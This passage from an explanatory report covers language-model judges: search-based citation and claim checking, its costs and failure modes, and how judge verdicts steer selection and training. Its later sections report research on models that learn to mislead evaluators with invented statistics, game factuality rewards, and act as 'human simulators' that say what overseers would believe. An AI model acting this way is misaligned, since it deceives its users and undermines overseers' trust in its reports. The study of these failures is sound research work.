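| GPT-5.1 with up to five database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with the program's findings in the prompt | 84.3% | 14.4% |
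| Program first, then GPT-5.1 for doubtful citations | 97.4% | 3.9% |

When GPT-5.1 could search the databases itself, it caught more bad citations but also flagged more genuine ones. It tended to flag a citation as soon as one lookup returned no match, even though a database may omit a genuine paper or list it under a slightly different title. When the program checked everything first and passed on only the doubtful cases, almost all the false alarms disappeared. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the last row as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere.

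False alarms matter more when bad citations are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 citations are bad, GPT-5.1 with its own lookups would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 4,730 genuine ones, so only 2% of its warnings would be right. Running the program first would raise that to about 20%. A person would still have to check every warning, but there would be a tenth as many.

The choice of judge also mattered much more here than on LLM-AggreFact. Working from memory, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5.1 with database lookups. Most of the genuine papers appeared at major machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and a strong model may have seen many of them in training. On LLM-AggreFact, a judge could not learn from any amount of training what an unseen document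 leaves out. A better judge can therefore replace a lookup for facts it is likely to have learned, but not for the contents of a private document.

Open web search can also slightly lower a judge's accuracy on a specialised subject. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a model correctly classified 60.0% of claims about United States Supreme Court decisions without search and 57.4% with OpenAI's web search tool. The search sometimes returned cases only loosely related to the claim.

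### What a verdict costs

Search makes grading slower and more expensive, though still cheaper than human marking. Badshah and colleagues measured how long GPT-4o mini took per verdict on 50 AmbigQA questions.

| Set-up | Model calls | Searches | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 0 | 1.7 seconds |
| One search | 1 | 1 | 3.2 seconds |
| SAGE, three rounds | 10 | 3 | 26.3 seconds |

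At April 2026 prices, a verdict from SAGE cost about $0.0043, or roughly $1.28 for 300 answers. The three searches account for about $0.0030 of the cost per verdict but only about three seconds of the time. The model calls take much longer because they run one after another. A developer can still grade 300 answers in minutes by running many in parallel.

The cost rises with the number of claims. At the same price, checking 1,000 answers with 20 claims each would cost about $86. *GANDR* (2026), a system that writes legal answers and checks them claim by claim, makes 4 + N model calls in each round for an answer with N claims. It averaged 9.4 calls with GPT-5.4 mini and 12.6 with GPT-5.4, because the larger model's answers contained more claims. Writing and checking answers to a 185-question test once cost about $2.45 with the smaller model, or 1.3 cents per question. The larger model cost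 roughly four times as much and was 2.2 percentage points more accurate.

A developer who already has the source may not need a language model to check claims against it. Kumar and colleagues also tested a small entailment model, which only estimates whether one text follows from another. It compared each claim with the source, and they combined the results in a graph. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. However, it wrongly flagged 92% of correct summaries that paraphrased their source.

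Training a model can require far more verdicts than running a benchmark. A million verdicts from SAGE would cost about $4,300 and take about 300 days if run one after another, compared with about 19 days for a judge that grades from memory.

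## Claims that retrieval does not settle

Search can make up for knowledge that a judge lacks if evidence about the claim exists where the judge can reach it, the judge finds it and reads it correctly, and the evidence is true.

Small failure rates compound. Suppose the judge can reach evidence for 90% of claims, it finds that evidence 90% of the time, 90% of the evidence is true, and the judge reads it correctly 90% of the time. Search then leads to a well-founded verdict on only about 66% of the claims (0.9⁴).

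### No evidence to find

Suppose a town library's opening date appears only in a ledger at the town hall. A search for the date returns the library's opening hours and pages about other towns' libraries. The judge gets the same useless results whether the candidate answer is 1911, which is true, or 1907, which is false.

Retrieval also cannot settle private facts, such as the price in a confidential contract, or new research results, which nobody has yet had time to repeat or dispute. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for long research reports and concede that it can only compare claims with existing literature. If the literature does not address a claim, someone has to run an experiment to check it.

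*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) measured how often a search leaves a claim undecided. Three people compared 320 claims from language models' answers with up to ten Google results per claim. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42.2% undecided. Some of the undecided claims were too vague to check, such as one about a review of nicotine research that didn't say which review. Evidence about others probably exists, because the results contained only titles, links and short extracts, and a full page might have settled them.

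### "Not supported" and "false"

A claim is unsupported if the judge has found no evidence for it, whether or not it is true. When the only record is the ledger, both 1907 and 1911 are unsupported, although only 1907 is false.

Missing evidence counts against a claim only if a true claim would probably have left a record. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, m the chance that the search finds nothing if the claim is true, and n the chance that it finds nothing if the claim is false. Then

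P(true | nothing found) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)n)

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the search. For the library date, the probability of an empty search might be 90% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false, so finding nothing lowers the chance that it is true only from 50% to 49%. Suppose the candidate also claims that a fire at the library killed twelve people last year. Newspapers would have covered it, so the probability of an empty search might be 2% if the claim is true and 99% if it is false, and finding nothing lowers the chance that it is true from 50% to 2%. A judge that rejects every claim it can't find therefore has good reason to reject the fire claim but not the date.

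Many systems allow only two verdicts, so they don't distinguish contradicted claims from undecided ones. Song and colleagues combined the two as "unsupported" because the search results had contradicted so few claims. When they tried three verdicts, their automatic judges did worse. *EAVer* (2026) uses the same two labels. The verifier in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) reports only whether the evidence conflicts with a claim, so undecided claims pass. *DecomposeRL* (2026) lets a model answer "I don't know" to the intermediate questions it generates, but the final verdict must be "supported" or "refuted".

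The choice of rule can change a score greatly. The table applies four rules to the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people check. The quarter point comes from *Nomad* (2026), which awards it when a claim cites a source the system cannot retrieve.

| Treatment of the 135 undecided claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 55% |
| Give each a quarter of a point | 66% |
| Leave them out | 95% |
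| Count them as right | 97% |

Merging "contradicted" and "undecided" into one verdict can also hide a difference between two models. Suppose each model writes 100 claims, of which search supports 60. Search contradicts 35 of the first model's remaining claims and leaves 5 undecided, while for the second model it contradicts 5 and leaves 35 undecided. Both score 60% under this rule, though the first has made many more demonstrable errors. The rule also favours well-documented subjects, because a model that gets every fact right about a small town will score lower than one that gets every fact right about Paris.

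### Missed and unread evidence

A search may find nothing only because the judge used the wrong search service. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave a GPT-5.4 agent the same 100 hard questions with each of three search services. The agent saw up to ten results per search and could open pages. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, marked whether each result or opened page contained enough information to answer the question correctly.

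| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with supporting evidence in view | 33 | 24 | 19 |
| Questions with a search result that contradicted the right answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |

Accuracy was nearly identical, but the failures differed. With Brave, the agent got at least eight questions wrong even though it had the evidence. With Firecrawl, it got at least seven right when no single result or page contained the answer, so it must have relied on memory, luck or a combination of sources. For 44 questions, at least one of the three runs was right, which suggests that a second service can find what the first one missed, although a second run with the same service might also have helped.

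Judges may also find the right page and not open it. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search, then tested Luna and six set-ups of open models with a fixed list of ten results per question, which always included a page with the current fact.

Search raised the models' accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. But when Luna ran its own searches, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases. With the fixed lists, 6.4% of answers were out of date when models read only snippets, compared with 1.3% when they cited a page they had opened. In one test from August 2026, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It then confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's site,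 although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

Models that open more pages may also be better in other ways, so the gap between 6.4% and 1.3% doesn't prove that reading the page prevents the error. A test in which researchers put the page in the prompt gives stronger evidence. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when it was given the page. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so having the right page did not always prevent the error.

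Walters and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's internal processing for an explanation. They gave it a prompt that stated a footballer's old club and included a page naming the new one. When the model answered incorrectly, the new club ranked above the old one at some of the later stages of processing, but below it at the end. A judge could be vulnerable in the same way, because a wrong candidate answer also puts a false statement in the prompt.

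Both studies tested models that answer questions, so applying their results to judges is an inference. Walters and colleagues had models check whether a given statement was accurate, which is close to what a judge does. Selvam and Ghosh's difficult questions are less like ordinary grading.

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on 621 sentences from research reports. SAFE, which searches for each claim and reads snippets, accepted only 40.6% of the supported sentences when it ran on GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted 98.9% of them, but the reported figures imply that it also accepted more than 70% of the unsupported ones. It tended to treat a source on the same topic as support for the claim. Huang and colleagues' own verifier, which asks detailed questions about each document it finds, accepted 88.2% of the supported sentences, and 85.7% of the sentences it accepted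 were supported. It cost about $1.16 per claim, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher.

Poor evidence can be worse than none. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 check the same claims with the same prompt but different evidence.

| Evidence | 63 claims from the open web | 55 climate claims from social media |
|---|---|---|
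| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Results of one keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Two rounds of search if needed | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Evidence that annotators had selected | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The fall from 81.0% to 38.1% is large, but the samples were small and the search was a simple keyword search. Claude may also have seen some of these public claims in training. Some of its errors may be sensible answers, since the benchmark marks "not enough information" wrong whenever better evidence would have settled the claim, even if the evidence the judge received was irrelevant.

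### False evidence

If a local blog wrongly says that the library opened in 1907 and five travel sites copy it, a search will return six pages for 1907 and perhaps one for the correct year, 1911. The six pages provide no more information than the blog alone, just as several judges that make all the same errors provide no more information than one. Text written by language models makes such copying easier. A model's wrong guess of 1907 can end up on a web page, and a related model that makes the same error may later find the page and treat it as confirmation.

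Judges often follow false evidence even when they would have been right without it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested models on 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Misleading edits to the evidence cut the English accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 80.00% to 16.84%, and accuracy fell further in languages with less training text. A language model judge also scored the reasoning behind each verdict. Those scores fell more slowly than accuracy, so the judge still gave good scores to some reasoning that led to the wrong verdict.

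Larger models have the weakness too. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on false claims that came with fabricated evidence. The models were good at recognising the claims as false when they saw no evidence, but with the most refined fabrications their accuracy fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% of its original level.

Judges can also give retrieved evidence too little weight. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), verifiers often kept their verdict after the researchers had removed the evidence that supported it, apparently in part because they relied on parametric knowledge. This reliance helps a judge reject a false page if its knowledge is correct, but makes it ignore a true page when that knowledge is wrong. As with a reference answer, overruling the source improves grading only if the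 judge is more accurate than the source.

When sources openly disagree, the judge at least has a sign that one of them may be wrong, which it lacks when it finds a single false page and nothing to contradict it. Of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people check, only 7 had search results that both supported and contradicted the same part of the claim. Contradictory results were common, however, on the hard questions that Selvam and Ghosh used.

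### Supported answers that are still wrong

A judge can assess groundedness well and correctness badly, even when it has the source. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (*Unjamming Deferrals*, 2026) built an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. It retrieves passages from a small set of policy documents and writes a reply with the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its replies to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. The groundedness scores exclude four blocked requests.

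| | Average human score | Average judge score | Kappa | Replies given the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 | 28 of 39 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 | 18 of 43 |

The average groundedness scores are almost equal, but a kappa of 0.400 means only moderate agreement on individual replies. On correctness, the judge gave higher scores than the people did and agreed with them on fewer than half of the replies.

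The human scores show the same gap between support and correctness. On the ten questions about the exam deferral policy, people gave every reply full marks for groundedness but an average of only 1.367 for correctness. For instance, if an assistant accurately quoted the rule for midterm exams to a student who had asked about finals, a judge that only compared the reply with the quoted passage would find nothing wrong.

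The experiment is small, with one assistant and a knowledge base of ten passages. The result also didn't hold when Farinas and colleagues ran the same model at full numerical precision through a different service, where kappa was 0.389 for groundedness and 0.463 for correctness. People agreed less about correctness than about groundedness, which would lower any judge's kappa on correctness.

### Remedies

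The simplest remedy is a third verdict of "cannot tell". *ElementCheck* (2026) includes one in its prompt, both for claims the search results don't cover and for claims on which they disagree. It would be better to keep these cases separate, because another search may settle a claim with no evidence, while conflicting evidence requires the judge to decide which source to trust. With three verdicts, a developer can report a range instead of a single score. For the claims Song and colleagues studied, the range would be 55% to 97%, assuming the sources are right.

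A third verdict, "not enough information", is also easy to misuse. Usmanova and colleagues found that language models gave it too often on scientific and informal claims, and that the distinction between it and "refuted" was unclear in all four of their datasets. Two checkers can also disagree widely about which claims have support. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that writes replies based on Reddit comments. One called 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were called unsupported by both. The extra verdict doesn't help with false evidence either, because a judge that has found a convincing false page has no grounds for using it.

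Weighing sources by origin does address false evidence. The judge would trust the town archive over a travel site and count pages that copy one another as a single source. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes work that assesses whether evidence is trustworthy as well as relevant. But checking origin alone would not have prevented the PayPal error, because the company's own website looks like the best possible source for the name of its chief executive. The judge also needed to check the article's date.

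People can review the remaining claims, but expertise alone helps less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues gave specialists 143 test sentences from reports in their own fields, mixed in with others, and the specialists judged 87 correctly (60.8%). Since 120 of the test sentences contained planted errors, at least 33 of the 56 mistakes must have been on those. When the specialists worked as auditors, comparing their own verdict with an AI agent's verdict and evidence, they had 90.9% right after three rounds.

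Auditing depends on someone having found the evidence. In the first of these rounds, the specialists corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes they had made on sentences the agent got right, but none of the 16 they had made on sentences the agent also got wrong. The project took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. For the library, access to the ledger would help more than a historian's expertise and a search engine.

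### How common these claims are

Claims that search can't settle may be rare if most everyday factual claims concern documented subjects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers some support. The study scored 12,681 claims that a chatbot made in conversations about 60 issues, rating their accuracy from 0 to 100. Of these, 95.7% scored above 50, and only 284, or 2.2%, scored exactly 50. Unsettled claims would be rare if a score of 50 meant that the scorer couldn't tell, but it could also mean that a claim was half true. An undocumented claim that sounds plausible could also easily score 80.

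Song and colleagues found 42.2%, which is nearly twenty times as high. Their claims came from a wider range of answers, including history and continuations of recent books, and people had only search snippets to judge them by. Neither figure estimates the share of claims that no source could settle. Estimating that share would require a much more thorough search for evidence on the undecided claims.

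Claims without good sources online may be a small share of all claims, but they are a larger share of the claims for which a judge needs search. This is because a model is most likely to have learned documented facts, as the largest models' near-complete coverage of Wikipedia facts suggests. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims have good sources online, and the judge already knows the truth about 900 of those but about none of the 50 without good sources. Those 50 are only 5% of all the claims, but half of the 100 that the judge cannot grade from memory.

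## What a model learns from a judge that cannot check it

A judge's wrong verdict on a benchmark makes one score less accurate. If a developer uses the verdicts to choose a model's answers or to train it, the error also affects what people read. Suppose a town library opened in 1911, but neither the judge nor any web page can confirm the date. If the judge prefers "3 May 1907" to a plain "1911", the user gets the wrong date, and a model trained on such verdicts may start adding invented dates to its other answers.

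### How verdicts select and train

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged. The model writes several answers, the judge picks one, and the user sees only that one. Researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of answers.

In preference training, the judge's verdicts mark one answer to each question as chosen and another as rejected. The developer then adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

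loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, p₀ is the probability it assigned before training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The truth affects the loss only through the judge's choice. If the judge chose 1907 over 1911, the loss falls as 1907 becomes more likely.

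In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each one gets a reward, such as 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. A popular algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If the judge accepts one answer out of four, the average is 0.25, so the accepted answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Training then makes the accepted answer more likely and the others less likely. If the judge accepts all four, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even if all four answers are false.

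### A worked example of selection

The following example uses invented figures to show how selection works. 40% of a model's answers are true, and 20% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones look very convincing to the judge. The judge picks at random from the convincing answers if there are any, and otherwise from all the answers.

A single answer looks convincing 26% of the time (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3). Of the convincing answers, 0.08 / 0.26 or 30.8% are true, compared with 0.32 / 0.74 or 43.2% of the rest. The chance that none of n answers looks convincing is 0.74ⁿ, so

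P(chosen answer is true) = (1 − 0.74ⁿ) × 0.308 + 0.74ⁿ × 0.432

The table shows the result and two variations. In the first variation, 26% of true answers and 26% of false ones look convincing. In the second, the original rates are swapped, so 30% of true answers and 20% of false ones look convincing.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer looks convincing | True, if false answers convince more often | True, if truth makes no difference | True, if true answers convince more often |
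|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 34.5% | 40% | 45.6% |
| 16 | 99% | 30.9% | 40% | 49.8% |

The second column is for the first two cases. In the third, the figures are 24%, 67% and 99%.

In all three cases, choosing from more answers produces a more convincing choice, but whether that choice is also more likely to be true depends on how truth and convincingness are related. As the number of answers, n, grows, the share of choices that are true approaches the share of true answers among those the judge finds convincing. Approval by Claude Opus 5.5 tripled the chance that a solar-cell answer was correct, so using it to select answers could help a great deal, while using Qwen3-14B would help little. This estimate treats all questions alike, though, and no judge can pick a true answer if the model never writes one.

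Most of the judges in earlier tests accepted true answers more often than false ones overall, as in the last column. But a judge can do the reverse on part of a test. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the wrong solar-cell answers that one system wrote from memory, but 77.6% of the correct answers from all six systems. Shared misconceptions and invented authority can also lead a judge to accept false answers more often than true ones.

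Training can teach a model to write the kind of answer the judge rates highly, whether or not it is true. If the model learned to write answers just like those the judge chose from sixteen candidates, 99% of its new answers would look convincing and 31% would be true. A developer who measured progress with the same judge would see approval rise from 26% to 99%, even though accuracy had fallen by nine points.

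Developers often limit such changes with a penalty. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. In theory, the best model under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, with β = 0.5 and r = 1 for convincing answers and 0 for others, convincing answers become 7.4 times as likely relative to the rest. They make up 72% of the answers, and 34.2% of all answers are true, about the same as with a choice from four. Every convincing answer, true or false, gains by the same factor, so the penalty limits the change without favouring true answers over false ones.

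### Revising an answer on the judge's advice

Some systems send the judge's criticisms back to the model, which rewrites its answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested one round of this on HaluEval questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the faults it found in each answer, and Llama 3.1 8B revised the answer. The researchers then compared the revisions with known answers automatically, without a judge.

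| Feedback to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 77% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the question and answer | 73% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the background knowledge | 78% |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 74% |
| Notice from the answer key when an answer was wrong | 81% |

The judge without the background knowledge made the answers worse. But simply telling the model to revise lowered accuracy almost as much, so most of the loss may come from asking a model to reconsider answers that were already right. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy fell by 7.3 points without the background knowledge and rose by 15.7 points with it. Two repeats gave similar results.

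On a test of instruction following, the complaints themselves clearly did harm. The share of requirements the model met fell from 84% to 70% when it revised using complaints from a judge that saw only the response, but rose to 87% when it was only told to revise. With the complaints, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken without them. The judge had never mentioned 146 of those 331 requirements; the model broke these while changing something else.

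Most real uses don't hide the whole task from the judge. In a follow-up test, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request with only the requirements on format, length and wording removed. The share of requirements met still fell by 8.0 points. These experiments show that acting on criticism from a judge that hasn't seen the full task can damage good answers. None of them trained a model, so they don't show how much of the damage a model would learn to repeat.

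### Training on human approval

The best-known evidence from training comes from a study with human judges, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards designed to match people's judgements. The study used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs.

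For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences and one trained to imitate people who had evaluated similar arguments. They rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests. After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

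People approved more of the answers after training, but the answers were barely more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
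| Passages, imitated evaluators | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Here the wrong answers also became more convincing, whereas the worked example assumes that an answer's convincingness stays fixed and that selection only changes which answers appear. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and argued more consistently than the original, which had sometimes begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The model trained to program wrote tangled code that people found hard to read. One of its programs passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

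In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness. The model's accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore likely came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from the training method.

The people in this study could see the passage or the program and lacked only time. A judge with no access to the facts is in a worse position, although fatigue does not affect it. The study used old, small models, and people measured the results but did not give the rewards directly. The study is therefore good evidence that training can make errors more convincing, but it does not show how often training with a current language model judge does so.

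*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined what an assistant claims when it does not know the truth. The assistant was told that a feature was good, bad or unknown, and then made claims about it. Before RLHF, it claimed the feature was good in 20.9% of the unknown cases and 11.8% of the bad ones. RLHF increased such claims substantially more in the unknown cases, which fits the idea that training on approval does the most harm where the model has no fact to report.

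### Rewards for factual accuracy

A developer can instead use VERISCORE or a similar pipeline to reward a model for claims that search results support. But the model can raise its score without becoming more useful.

A model can raise its score by saying less. If the reward is the share of claims that have support, an answer with one safe fact scores 100%, while an answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 90%. A model can also raise its score by changing the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

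They designed a reward to prevent both:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search supports. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and of the judge's preference. The extra 1 in the first term avoids division by zero and penalizes very short answers, so a single supported claim scores 0.5 instead of 1. The term can still favor short answers, since three supported claims out of three (0.75) beat 30 out of 40 (0.73).

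The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on six benchmarks before training and after training with different versions of the reward. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
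| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made these answers less relevant, though not less detailed. Adding a reward for detail produced the highest accuracy and nearly the highest number of supported claims, but the least useful answers, because the model padded them with true general statements that had little to do with the question. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and the judge's preference instead, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers more often than not, and accuracy was less than two points lower than with the reward for accuracy alone. A judge can tell from the text whether an answer addresses the question, even without knowing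 the facts.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise combines a factuality reward with a reward for answers people prefer and a penalty for excessive length.

The share of supported claims rose by 23.1 points when training rewarded accuracy and preference. This is strong evidence that a reward based on search can reduce unsupported claims. However, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used VERISCORE for the final measurement, with different models inside it, and nobody checked the claims by hand. Because the score counts undocumented claims as unsupported, training on it discourages a model from stating the library's opening date, even correctly, when the only record is a ledger in the town hall.

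The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* treats such claims the opposite way. An answer earns 0 if the documents contradict any part of it and 1 otherwise. With no document about the library, answers of 1907 and 1911 would both earn 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded training questions with fewer than three documents, so this problem rarely arose in training, and their results provide little evidence about undocumented subjects.

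On documented subjects, the rate of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell by 39.3%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of response quality, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on a VERISCORE reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit than a graded score, which gives a model partial credit for changes of style that mislead the checker.

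### Rewards and admitting ignorance

The same model learned to answer "I don't know". It gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, and it largely kept its accuracy when the prompt required a best guess. Both benchmarks have known answers, so these results are more reliable than those for long answers.

"I don't know" does not contradict any document, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. A model trained only to maximize this reward would never guess. The penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the trained model answering questions it can answer.

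*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives "I don't know" a different reward. A short answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the known answer, 0.1 if it is "I don't know" and 0 if it is wrong. A guess with probability q of being right scores q on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever q is above 0.1. A developer who wanted the model to answer only when it was more likely right than wrong would have to raise the reward for "I don't know" to 0.5.

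This works because the developer has the right answers. If a reference-free judge gave the reward, the model would earn more reward on average by guessing whenever the judge's chance of accepting the guess was above the reward for "I don't know". Suppose the judge accepts 70% of plausible dates, and the model's guess of 1907 has a 5% chance of being right. Guessing would earn 0.7 on average and "I don't know" would earn 0.1, so the model would learn to guess, and it would still do so if "I don't know" earned 0.5.

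### Training with and without references

Some developers train on a judge's verdicts with good results. Shi and colleagues, who wrote the RefEval prompt for judging with a reference, also used it to train two small models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions for about $40 in total. Each model first learned to imitate the references, then wrote five answers to each instruction and judged them itself, comparing every pair. The best and worst answers became the chosen and rejected answers for one round of preference training.

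The table gives scores on two benchmarks in which a GPT-4-class judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Stage | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then trained on its own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
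| Then trained on its own verdicts, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Training on verdicts from a judge that had no references added 11.6 to 16.3 points. Showing the judge the references added another 2.3 to 5.6 points, even though the model had already learned to imitate them. Weaker references from GPT-4o mini also worked better than none.

These results are evidence that a model can learn something useful from a judge that lacks the answers. Many of the instructions ask for things a judge can assess by reading the response, such as following a format or covering every part of a request. But the benchmarks don't check whether claims are true. In the worked example, the judge's approval rises with selection even as accuracy falls, so a higher score from another judge doesn't rule out a fall in accuracy here. References helped both models substantially in coding and mathematics,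 which suggests that at least some of the benefit comes from more correct answers. Checking the factual claims in the trained models' answers would show whether training made them more or less accurate.

### Learning what the judge would believe

In most of these cases the model may have no more information than the judge. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about what happens when the model has more.

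"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after a given series of actions, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video, the system must in some sense have predicted the tampering. The developers therefore train an added part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label its answers only in simple cases, where people are confident of what happened.

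Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator puts into words what the system has worked out, while the human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe. People are right in the simple cases, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well in training. They differ only when the video would mislead a person, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

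Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 30 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator contradicts those 30 labels and the human simulator contradicts none, so training favours the simulator.

The same argument applies to a language model judge. Suppose a model has learned that the library opened in 1911, but the judge treats 1907 as correct. Training on the judge's verdicts rewards the model for answering 1907. If this happens often enough, the model might learn to say what the judge would accept, even on questions that never came up in training. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes a similar argument about a model that answers questions. Even if the training answers contain no mistakes, they don't reward telling the truth over saying whatever the questioner thinks is true.

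This happens only if the model knows something the judge does not, the model can predict the judge's beliefs, and nothing else in training favours the honest rule. The last condition is the most doubtful. Christiano and colleagues say that translating its own understanding may be the most natural way for a model to answer, and that it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject any method with a plausible way to fail. A developer who wants to know how likely the failure is needs experiments.

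One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could earn this reward without being honest. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers would vary with that state.

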